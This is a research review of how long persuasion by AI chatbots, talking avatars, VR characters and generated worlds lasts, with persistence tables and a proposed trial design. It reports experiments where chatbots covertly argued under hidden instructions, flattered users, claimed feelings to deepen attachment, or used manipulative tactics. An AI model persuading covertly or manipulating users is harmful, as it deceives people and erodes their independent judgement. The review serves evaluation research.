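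Readers have a reason to doubt fiction from the start, because they know the author made it up. Appel and Richter (2007) found that fictional stories influenced readers' beliefs more after two weeks than on the day of reading. The pooled data don't confirm that this is typical. Stories' lead in changing beliefs rose from 0.02 to 0.11, but the interval for the later figure runs from −0.11 to 0.34, so the rise could easily be chance.

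### A game about prejudice in Hungary

The on-screen intervention most similar to VR perspective-taking is an online game. In *Seeing the World Through the Other's Eye*, Simonovits, Kézdi and Kardos (2017) had young Hungarian adults play either a perspective-taking game designed to reduce prejudice against Roma people, a stigmatized minority, or an unrelated game. The perspective-taking game reduced prejudice by about half the difference in prejudice between far-right and center-right voters, and the effect lasted at least a month. Players also became less hostile to refugees, whom the game did not target.

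Simonovits and colleagues registered their design before collecting data and report every planned analysis, so they are unlikely to have picked only the outcomes that worked. Their result shows that a brief experience can reduce openly stated prejudice for a month, even without a headset. Because the other group played an unrelated game, the study can't rule out that a written account of the same events would have worked as well.

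### Ten minutes on a doorstep

In deep canvassing, a canvasser listens to voters without judging and asks them to connect the issue to their own lives. In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) describe a trial in South Florida in which 56 canvassers spoke with 501 voters for about ten minutes each. Prejudice against transgender people fell more than Americans' prejudice against gay people did between 1998 and 2012, and the reduction lasted three months.

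The result needed checking more than most because in 2015 *Science* had retracted a famous canvassing study by LaCour and Green, after Broockman, Kalla and a colleague reported irregularities in its data. Kalla and Broockman ran three further field experiments with 6,869 voters, published in 2020. In one, canvassers who only gave arguments about immigration had no effect, while those who also exchanged personal stories with voters reduced hostile attitudes by d = 0.08 for at least four months. Deep canvassing seems to have a lasting effect, though probably a small one.

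### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and a chatbot argued against that evidence. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and according to the abstract, the effect was undiminished two months later. If so, the persistence ratio is about 100 percent.

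*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), by the same researchers, gives the original effects as d = 0.79 and 1.15. It also reports two new experiments, with 2,193 people, that repeated the original while changing one feature at a time. The AI still reduced belief when participants knew it would try to change their minds, when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, when the AI's replies were half as long, and when participants got one tailored message instead of a conversation. The effect became much smaller only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts and arguments. A comparison group chatted with the AI about unrelated subjects, so regression to the mean doesn't explain the drop in belief.

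These experiments measured belief right after the conversation, so they replicate the immediate effect but don't test whether it lasts two months. The original effects may also be somewhat high. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials in which AI dialogues reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

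### Political opinions after a month or two

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with AI models that were trying to persuade them. A month later, the researchers resurveyed some of those who had talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained. A 200-word message by the same model moved opinions by 6.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and a conversation moved them about three points further. The one-month figures are for conversations, so they don't show whether the extra three points lasted.

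*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that AI conversations reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. The AI didn't make people more confident when it argued for what they already believed.

Velez and colleagues provide the most detailed record of how an effect fades, in a pilot for their main experiment. They built a chatbot platform and paid people to discuss social media on it. For a random half of the 4,423 participants, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue that social media benefits mental health. For the rest, it had instructions to give a balanced account. The researchers removed both sets of instructions after about a week and kept asking the same five questions for two months. The table shows the gap between the two groups in standard deviations.

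| Weeks after the first survey | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the groups | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The persistence ratio was 58 percent after three weeks and 16 percent after nine. Each gap has a margin of error of about 0.08, so seven measurements of more than 2,300 people can't determine the shape of the decline. The figures fit both exponential decay with a half-life of 27 days and an early drop to a low, steady level.

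### AI and expert persuaders, months later

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers as the 2025 paper, has a much longer follow-up. It compared AI models with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. Each chatted by text with British participants about policy, typically for 14 minutes. The AI models were more persuasive than every group, including debaters who had practiced against them. Their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, which suggests that it was more persuasive because it fit in more information.

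In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, the team questioned the participants again. About 69 percent of the original group (2,782 people) answered. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, a persistence ratio of 14 percent. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, a ratio of 5 percent, and was indistinguishable from zero. The team hadn't registered the follow-up in advance, but similar shares of the AI and human groups returned, and the AI's lead remained after corrections for dropout.

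An effect of 1.9 points is small, but if the AI's effect had decayed exponentially at the rate the 2025 study found over its first month, it would have been practically zero after ten months. It seems that most of the effect disappears early and a small part fades much more slowly. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and participants.

In another experiment, the effect on behavior did not last detectably. Participants talked with an AI or a professional fundraiser about the charity Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. When participants got a new £1 and the same choice about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

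### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

Researchers arranged all these conversations, but Velez and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot slips arguments into everyday use. For eight weeks, 3,160 American voters used the chatbot for their own purposes. For some, it had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, when the subject came up naturally. This shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary version for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted opinion by 0.36.

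The researchers also express these results as 1 and 21 percentage points, meaning how many more people would vote for or against a payment of $1,500 a month, with undecided people counted as opponents. Those figures aren't comparable with the 12.9 points from the expert study. On the original five-point scale, the open conversation moved opinion by 0.49, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which nearly matches the British result.

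The covert persuasion failed partly because people rarely encountered it. Forty percent of the covert group never saw a mention of basic income, even after the team added features to steer conversations toward economics. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words of argument when the persuasion was open. Even so, the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the comparison group did, and was less willing to keep using it.

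Velez and colleagues planned to question everyone again after four weeks but dropped the follow-up because the covert effect was so small, so they didn't measure how long the larger effect of the open conversation lasted. If that effect faded like the AI's in the British study, about 0.05 of the 0.36 would remain after ten months, not much more than the covert effect on the day it was measured.

### The results side by side

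The ratios in the table describe different kinds of effect. The ratio for stories describes how much more persuasive they are than other messages, while most of the others describe an effect compared with an unrelated conversation.

| Experience | People | Effect at first | Delay | Effect left | Persistence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story instead of another message (Oschatz and Marker) | 2,834, then 2,459 | d = 0.14 | 62 days on average | d = 0.16 | 114% |
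| Game about prejudice (Simonovits and colleagues) | Young adults in Hungary | Half the gap between far-right and center-right voters | 1 month | Still present | Unknown |
| Deep canvassing (Broockman and Kalla) | 501 | More than the fall in homophobia, 1998–2012 | 3 months | Still present | Unknown |
| AI on conspiracy theories (Costello and colleagues, 2024) | 2,190 | d = 0.79 and 1.15 | 2 months | Undiminished | About 100% |
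| AI on social media (Velez and colleagues) | 2,922, then 2,504 | 0.17 SD | 3 weeks | 0.10 SD | 58% |
| The same, later | 2,550 | 0.17 SD | 9 weeks | 0.03 SD | 16% |
| AI on politics (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | Users of GPT-4o | About 9 points | 1 month | 3 to 4 points | 36–42% |
| AI on politics (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 2,782 in both groups | 12.9 points | 5–10 months | 1.9 points | 14% |
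| Human persuaders, same study | As above | 7.3 points | 5–10 months | 0.4 points | 5% |
| AI fundraising, same paper | 2,888 at first | 21 pence of £1 | 4.5 months | Not detectable | Unknown |
| Open AI argument on basic income (Velez and colleagues) | 1,406 | 0.36 SD | None | Not measured | Unknown |
| Covert AI argument on basic income, same study | 2,566 | 0.034 SD | None | Not measured | Unknown |

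A single chat about policy seems to lose more than half of its effect within about a month and keep perhaps a seventh for most of a year, but the conspiracy dialogues are the clear exception.

### What goes with persistence?

The studies differ in subject, participants and measures all at once, so comparing them can only suggest why some effects last longer than others.

The elaboration likelihood model, a standard theory of persuasion, predicts that attitudes last longer when people form them by thinking carefully about arguments. This would favor conversations, in which people have to respond. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that prompting people to think by having them interact with an AI persuades them much more than a single generic message, though this concerns the immediate effect. The 2026 study by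 Hackenburg and colleagues bears more directly on persistence. They reasoned that the AI's long, rapid messages left people less time to think of objections, so its effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. It didn't, but given the margins of error, either effect could have kept anything from almost nothing to about a quarter of its original size.

Personal relevance fits the pattern better. The believers in conspiracy theories chose the subject and gave their own reasons, which the AI answered, whereas in the political studies the researchers chose the issues. Giving a chatbot information about the user is a different kind of personalization, and it added less than half a point to the immediate effect in the 2025 study.

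The type of belief could explain the same contrast. Someone who learns that a piece of evidence is false has little reason to start believing it again, whereas news and friends continue to influence an opinion about taxes. The pilot on social media weakly supports this explanation. The gap in agreement that scientists consider social media harmful was 0.19 at first and still 0.11 eight weeks later, while the gap in agreement that social media does more good than harm fell from 0.07 to zero. But this is one item out of five, and the researchers hadn't registered the analysis in advance.

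Lasting effects don't always come from facts, however. When canvassers went door to door in the United States, exchanging stories with people reduced prejudice, while arguments alone did not. But in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots told to imitate deep canvassing were less persuasive than chatbots simply told to be persuasive. Perhaps people value a canvasser's interest in them more than a chatbot's, or perhaps prejudice responds to different things than policy opinions do.

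Repetition has the least evidence behind it, although it most distinguishes a companion app from a campaign. Velez and colleagues found no sign that the covert effect grew from week to week. The third of participants with the most predicted openings for the topic had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but were not persuaded more. The study tested only occasional short remarks, and a daily argument might have a larger effect. Among people who had an opening to discuss basic income within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.10, compared with 0.06 for an opening within a week and 0.03 for everyone. This pattern is only suggestive, because the groups depend on what participants chose to discuss, but it is what one would expect if the effect of each remark wore off within days and repetition only renewed it.

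The medium seems to matter little for stories. At follow-up, printed stories had an advantage of 0.18 over other messages, and audio and video stories had an advantage of 0.16. None of the studies in the table used a headset, and several still found effects after a month or more.

By this measure, the future-self program for students looks ordinary, because it took three weeks rather than one chat and students still lost most of their gains in vividness and connectedness within six months. The checkpoint film's effect on how fully human Palestinians seemed to students had a persistence ratio of almost 90 percent after five months. Among the text chats, only the conspiracy dialogues come close to that, and they had far more participants. Either the film did something that text rarely does, or its small follow-up sample overstates how well its effect lasted.

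## What is known about persuasion by AI-generated characters and worlds?

The chatbots that changed opinions for a month or more used typed text. AI systems can now also speak, show a face, remember earlier conversations and build a scene for the user to walk through. A generated experience is an interactive character, scene or world that an AI system produces or adapts during use. Researchers have tested the immediate effects of several kinds of generated experience, but they have rarely questioned people again after use ended.

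### What AI systems can generate in late 2026

A world model is an AI system that predicts how an environment will change and how a user's actions will affect it. In January 2026, Google released a prototype that let paying subscribers in the United States create and explore their own worlds, with the model generating the path ahead as they moved (Google's *Project Genie* announcement). In October, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a successor that adds sound, more advanced physics and natural human motion. Users describe a scene in words or supply a picture, then explore and change it in real time. Subscribers got access on November 18 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

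Characters take less work to build. In *Future You*, Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025) turned a selfie and a voice recording into a talking portrait of the user 30 years older. An image model aged the face, a speech model cloned the voice and a language model wrote the older self's memories. In *Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality*, Lim, Schmälzle and Bente (2024) had users meet health coaches run by GPT-4 in a virtual living room, where the coaches looked at them and answered aloud. Google DeepMind's Veo generates video with sound.

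In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of them used general assistants such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps.

Most VR research uses fixed scenes. In Herrera's experiment, everyone who lost a virtual home went through the same events in the same order. A generated character can answer the user's own objection, as the chatbots that discussed conspiracy theories did. Another session costs little, and the experience has no set end. But researchers can't hold a model's words constant across groups, only its instructions and facts.

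### Does a voice or a face add anything to text?

Albrecht and colleagues built on an earlier text chatbot, also called Future You, that played the user's older self. They report that 15 minutes with it reduced young adults' anxiety and made them feel more connected to their future selves. In their own experiment, 92 people talked for seven to ten minutes with either a simulated older self, presented as a text chatbot, a cloned voice or a talking portrait, or a neutral voice that did not play the older self.

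All three versions strengthened the connection to the future self more than the neutral voice did, by 0.60 points for text, 0.76 for voice and 0.74 for the portrait. The three formats did not differ significantly. But with only 23 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.83 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a moderate advantage for a face. The researchers measured the effect only right after the conversation.

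They conclude that how compelling a conversation feels matters more than its form, because people who rated it as more persuasive also gained more (r = 0.39). But people gave those ratings after the conversation, and those who felt changed by it may have rated it higher for that reason. The format also affected the topics: text users mostly discussed careers, while voice and portrait users talked more about the meaning of their lives. The comparison was therefore not matched, even though the instructions were identical.

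There is little evidence on the effect of voice alone. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that spoken conversations with language models shifted opinions compared with a control group, even when the models were not instructed to persuade. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that a language model persuaded people in both text and audio, but the audio group had only 24 people, who could also read a transcript.

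Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite research that found a minimal advantage of political video over text. A search in December 2026 found no experiment comparing AI-generated video with the same content as text. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found almost no difference between AI and human persuaders (g = 0.02). It also compared single messages with conversations, but not text with voice or video.

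### A talking whale, two months later

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) come closest to testing lasting influence in *Whale You Go Green?*. They randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups talked aloud for at least five minutes with an animated avatar, which was a beluga whale, a likeness of the activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a chatbot, and the last had no conversation. All five AI systems had the same facts about packaging. Before and after, participants made hypothetical choices between two equally priced products, one with less packaging, in each of four categories, such as soap and snacks.

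All four avatars increased the number of low-packaging choices by 0.40 to 0.61 out of four, compared with no conversation. The fairest test of format compares the unnamed woman avatar with the text chatbot, because neither had a special persona and their instructions were parallel. The avatar produced 0.40 more low-packaging choices than the chatbot (interval 0.10 to 0.67), or roughly 0.4 standard deviations. That is a little more than the 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations that headsets add in matched comparisons, but the avatar added a face, a voice and spoken input from the user all at once, so any of these could be responsible.

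The text chatbot had almost no effect (0.002 choices), although text chatbots have changed opinions in many other experiments. It was told to have an ordinary conversation about sustainability, and might have done better if told to persuade. The avatars also had no detectable effect on how much people said they would donate to a climate cause, or on their willingness to share climate information.

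About two months later, 287 people returned and chose again. The table shows how much more each group had improved since the start than the group without a conversation. The first two columns are calculated from the published averages for the people who returned. The last column shows the researchers' estimate, which adjusts for starting scores, personal characteristics and dropout.

| Group | Right after | Two months later | Two months later, adjusted |
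|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Greta Thunberg likeness | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Emma Watson likeness | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Unnamed woman | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Text chatbot | −0.03 | −0.14 | −0.05 |

For the three human avatars, the average lead fell from 0.50 to 0.17, a persistence ratio of about a third. The adjusted estimates give a ratio closer to two thirds. Each adjusted figure has a margin of error between 0.44 and 0.50, so the data are consistent with both almost complete fading and no fading.

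Only the whale's lead was statistically significant at the follow-up. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn suggest that the animal was a memorable cue, and one participant wrote, "I didn't think it would stick with me but it did." But the whale did not significantly outperform the other avatars, so its rise may be due to chance.

These ratios can't show how long the effect of one conversation lasts, because the researchers ran another session with the same avatars in August 2026, before the follow-up. A software fault left few complete records of that session, so it is unclear how many people had a second conversation. Some of the effect measured at two months may have come from that session, only a few weeks earlier.

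### Language-model characters in a headset

Lim and colleagues had 40 people talk with a health coach in VR and 20 chat with a similar coach in text. The VR users felt much more present in the coach's surroundings (3.57 versus 2.35 on a five-point scale, d = 1.7) and somewhat more connected to the coach (d = 0.6). Afterwards, the researchers offered everyone snacks as thanks and noted whether they chose healthy ones. They analyzed those choices only among VR users, to see whether having a coach of the same gender mattered, so the experiment doesn't show whether VR made the coach more persuasive than text.

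Headsets can also collect information that a text chatbot lacks. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people talk in VR with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received the user's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer the user's state and adapt its tone. In those conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale (interval 0.06 to 1.07). People moved toward the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without.

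The body data may not be the cause, because Wei and colleagues removed the instructions along with the data, and the instructions alone could have made the chatbot more persuasive. With the data and instructions, the chatbot also asked fewer questions and made more statements, which might be more persuasive regardless of the body data. When participants learned halfway through that the chatbot could read their bodies, the gap in how persuasive they rated it shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but how far their opinions moved did not clearly change. Knowing about the sensing may have made people more critical of the chatbot without reducing its influence on them. However, the disclosure always came before the third conversation, so fatigue or practice could also explain the lower ratings.

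Everyone in that study wore a headset, nobody saw an avatar, and the researchers measured opinions only right after each conversation. A search found no trial of a persuasive language-model character in VR with a later follow-up. The closest is Chang, Che and Zhang's trial of public-speaking coaches, which had a one-month follow-up, but those coaches taught a skill rather than trying to change opinions.

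### Four weeks of daily conversation

Unlike the participants in all these experiments, people who use companion apps return to them. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between OpenAI and MIT, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation.

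By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. These changes were tiny (coefficients of 0.02) and could be seasonal, since the study had no group that didn't use a chatbot. Voice users were a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users who spent the same amount of time with it. But the voices also led people to use the chatbot for longer: 5.6 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one, compared with 4.4 for text. Because people who spent more time were lonelier and more dependent, adjusting for time may hide part of the voices' effect.

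That link between time and loneliness doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely, because participants chose how long to talk. Novelty may also have favored the voices. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper on the same trial, reports that nearly 70 percent of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode.

Kirk and colleagues varied the character's behavior instead of its voice. They adjusted the internal activity of an open language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking." The more relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the user, while the less relationship-seeking ones were formal and distant. Each of the 2,028 participants talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

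At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. People became more attached even as they found the AI less engaging. Those with a warm version felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. They also came to see the AI as less of a tool and more of a friend, by 14 points. Emotional and social health did not differ between the groups.

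People in the trial who had used the warm versions were also 4.9 points more likely to think that AI systems are really conscious. The warm versions claimed to have feelings and experiences, so this may be ordinary persuasion through repeated claims. By comparison, the covert arguments in the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues hardly changed opinions.

A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later. The warm versions had no detectable effect on this group's belief in AI consciousness (0.9 points) or wish for AI companionship (1.3 points). Kirk and colleagues infer that changing beliefs about AI in general takes repeated conversations. But the daily users answered at the end of their four weeks, soon after their last conversation. A single conversation may have had an effect that faded within the month, and the effect on daily users might also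 have faded after another month.

Some participants' chatbots could draw on their earlier conversations. These participants rated the AI's memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the rest. Memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend (3 points) and more conscious (4.5 points), but had no effect on how likable or engaging people found it, or on their health.

A newer trial suggests that frequent conversations with an AI can change how people see other humans. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 Americans to a flattering, a challenging or a neutral AI, or to none. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The AI didn't need to argue for the effect described in the title, so a test that only measures whether users agree with an AI's claims would miss it.

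### What remains when use stops

A few studies measured people after they had stopped or changed their use of an AI system. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), participants who had given up AI for a period were still less lonely than the control group two weeks after they were free to use it again. They were still using AI less, so the benefit may have come from this lower use rather than a lasting effect of the break.

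*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who relied on it more for companionship had lower well-being, apparently because they had less contact with people. Nobody assigned users to the app, so loneliness may have led people to use it. Of the 439, 108 had stopped using chatbots, but the main analysis counts them as having zero use and doesn't examine whether their earlier use had lasting effects.

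The best evidence of a lasting change in behavior comes from medicine. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients had access to a chatbot until the end of their doctor's visit. Three to six months later, they went to the doctor about as often as other patients, but the chatbot still affected which diagnostic tests they had. Either one exposure changed what patients asked for, or it led them to consult other AI tools on their own. The second explanation matters for persuasion because an AI system could have a lasting influence by leading people to use AI again.

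The table shows how far researchers have followed each kind of experience.

| Experience | Latest measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken conversation with an avatar on a screen (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn) | 2 months later, with a possible second conversation in between | A third to two thirds left for human avatars, with wide margins |
| Daily chatbot use, text or voice (Fang and colleagues) | End of four weeks of use | Small differences between text and voice |
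| Daily use of a warm or cold chatbot (Kirk and colleagues) | End of four weeks of use | More attachment to warm versions and more belief in AI consciousness |
| Spoken argument with a chatbot in VR (Wei and colleagues) | Same session | Larger shift with body data and instructions to adapt |
| AI-generated video compared with text | No experiment found | Unknown |
| Persuasion in a generated world | No experiment found | Unknown |

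No trial in the table combines a headset, a character that adapts to the user, repeated sessions and a measurement weeks after the last one. Researchers cannot estimate the combined effect by adding up the separate effects, because changing the format also changed what people talked about in the 2025 Future You experiment. For generated worlds, the evidence is missing partly because subscribers got access to Genie 4 less than three weeks before December 5, 2026, so even a trial that began on the first day could not yet have a one-month follow-up.

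## How should AI systems that generate experiences be tested for lasting influence?

Developers can't wait six months for a follow-up before every release, so they judge a model's persuasiveness from tests that take days. Google DeepMind questions people before and after a typed chat, while xAI has one model play a word game against another. OpenAI no longer counts persuasion among the severe risks it tracks.

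### What developers and governments measure now

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) determines which dangerous capabilities the company must assess before it releases a model. The first version included persuasion. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes that version's highest danger level for persuasion in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. That level covered "potentially interactive" content that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest, which would include a generated world that adapts to its user.

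Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, leaves persuasion out. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it will handle persuasion through the Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These approaches do not measure how far a model moves people's opinions or how long the change lasts.

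By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later. In version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably follow. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory, and the definition does not specify how long the changes must last.

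Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied the threshold. Of 610 people in the UK, 421 chatted with a model that was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments. Everyone rated their view before and after, and could sign a petition or offer a donation. Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures but was not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google DeepMind concluded that it was not near the threshold. The comparison between the two models is weak reassurance because, even if each had talked with all 421 people, the study could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.19 standard deviations or more.

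The company's researchers then ran a much larger set of nine experiments, with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* defines manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by creating false urgency. Participants exchanged messages with a model about a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement, or turned over cards that argued for one side. In the same sitting, they rated their view again and had a chance to act on it, for example by giving up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

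Google DeepMind still assesses new models for harmful manipulation. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this risk that covers both internal and outside testing.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports results from MakeMeSay, a game that OpenAI developed. One model has 15 turns to get another model to say a codeword without using the word itself, and it loses if the other model guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8 percent of its games, compared with 13 percent for the older Grok 4. xAI concluded that the model does not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion. But the game rewards steering a conversation without detection, and the opponent was a small, older model, so the score reveals little about whether Grok can change a person's mind.

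Among government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute has done the most. It worked with Oxford University on the 2026 comparison of AI models with debaters and canvassers, and its researchers took part in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

| Who ran the test | What they measured | Format | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind | Beliefs, petitions, use of a bonus | Typed chat | Same sitting |
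| xAI | Wins in a codeword game | Text between two models | No people took part |
| Anthropic, in a 2024 study | Agreement with a claim | One written argument | Same sitting |
| UK AI Security Institute and partners, 2025 | Political opinions | Typed chat | 1 month |
| UK AI Security Institute and partners, 2026 | Policy opinions and donations | Typed chat | 5 to 10 months for opinions, 4.5 for donations |

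Every test in the table used text. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind will next study audio, video and images, as well as models that can take actions. The company should do this by its own standards, because its framework aims to assess the systems people are likely to build with a model, which now include talking characters.

European law is broader. Article 5 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A recital (an explanatory passage before the articles) warns that virtual reality could make such techniques easier because it gives more control over what a person perceives. The Act sets no minimum duration, so one seriously harmful decision could be enough. It also doesn't prescribe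 a test, and no ethical experiment could fully provide one, because researchers can't justify inflicting real harm on volunteers. For that reason, Akbulut and colleagues set a lower bar than significant harm.

### How a same-day score can mislead

A score measured immediately after the experience overstates lasting influence if the effect fades. In the 2026 British study, the AI's effect had shrunk to 14 percent of its original size after 5 to 10 months. If the effect faded by the same proportion, a model that scored 0.20 immediately would score about 0.03 after that time.

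Testers could estimate lasting influence by multiplying a system's first score by 0.14 only if every system kept the same share of its effect. In conversations, the measured share ranges from 5 percent to about 100 percent. Nobody has a precise figure for generated characters, or any figure for generated worlds. Two systems with the same score on the day could therefore have very different scores a month later.

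The same score can also understate the harm, because some harms need only one act. The AI fundraiser in the British study had no detectable effect on giving months later, but people had already given the extra money on the first day. An election depends on opinion on polling day, and if an effect has a half-life of 21 days, as in the decay example at the start, 91 percent of it remains after three days. A useful test would therefore measure influence minutes later for a payment, days later for a vote, and months later for a belief that guides many later choices.

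Repetition could turn a tiny effect into a large one. Suppose that a daily session adds e to a person's attitude, and that a share r of the accumulated effect survives until the next session. If every session adds the same amount, the total climbs toward

ceiling = e / (1 − r).

If a session's effect has a half-life of 21 days, the fraction r that remains after one day is 0.5^(1/21), or about 0.967. Daily sessions that each add only 0.02 standard deviations would push the total effect toward 0.62 standard deviations, and half of that would build up in the first three weeks. A test of one session would need about 39,000 people per group to detect an effect of 0.02.

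Sessions may not all add the same amount of influence. Velez and colleagues found no sign that the effects of covert remarks about basic income built up over eight weeks. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, beliefs about AI consciousness changed after four weeks of conversations and not detectably after one, although the two groups answered after different delays.

Practice could also make an effect grow after the experience ends, as may happen when patients treated for a fear of flying take real flights. A companion character could have users practice confiding in it or buying things from it. The habit would form over the following weeks, so a questionnaire on the first day would show little.

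### What a better trial would look like

A trial that could detect all of these effects needs at least three groups. One only answers the survey questions, to measure changes due to news, the season or repeated surveys. A second has a typed chat with the AI system. The third meets the same system as a generated character or explores a generated world.

A group that sees no persuasion is important because it shows how much each form of persuasion influences people. Akbulut and colleagues compared their model with cards that also argued for one side, so their results measure what a conversation adds to one-sided text. In the health experiments, the cards contained invented reviews from a focus group and were unusually convincing, which may partly explain why the model looked weak.

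It is hard to match a talking character and a text chat on both time and content, because people speak at roughly 150 words a minute and read at about 240. Ten minutes with the character delivers around 1,500 words, while ten minutes of reading delivers up to 2,400. The AI's lead over trained debaters disappeared when researchers held it to human speed and message length, so the difference in word count alone could hide an advantage of the character. One solution is to give both versions the same facts, goal and ten minutes, and to slow the text to the pace of speech for a random half of the chat group. Researchers can then check the transcripts to see how many of the facts each person received.

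Even then, the model will use different words with different people. Playing a recording of one user's session to another user would keep the content the same but remove the interaction. If the recording worked as well as the live session, the system's ability to respond would not explain its influence.

Researchers should register their main outcomes before collecting data. One should be a belief that they ask about in the same words every time. Another should be a choice with real consequences that participants can repeat at each follow-up, such as dividing a new £1 bonus between themselves and a charity.

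People who are asked the same question many times may remember their earlier answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would look like a lasting effect. To check for this, researchers could ask a random fifth of each group the question for the first time at the last follow-up.

Researchers should follow up at least twice, perhaps 4 and 12 weeks after the last session, to show how the effects decline over time. Half of the people in each persuasive group should have one session and the other half a session every weekday for four weeks.

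### How many people it takes

A trial needs about 390 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an immediate effect of 0.20. If 40 percent of that effect persists, the follow-up has to detect an effect of 0.08. Because this effect is 2.5 times smaller, the trial needs 2.5², or 6.25, times as many people.

| What the trial must detect | Size of the gap | People who finish, per group | People recruited, if 30% drop out |
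|---|---|---|---|
| Effect right after the experience | 0.20 | 390 | No follow-up needed |
| Effect four weeks later, if 40% persists | 0.08 | 2,450 | 3,500 |
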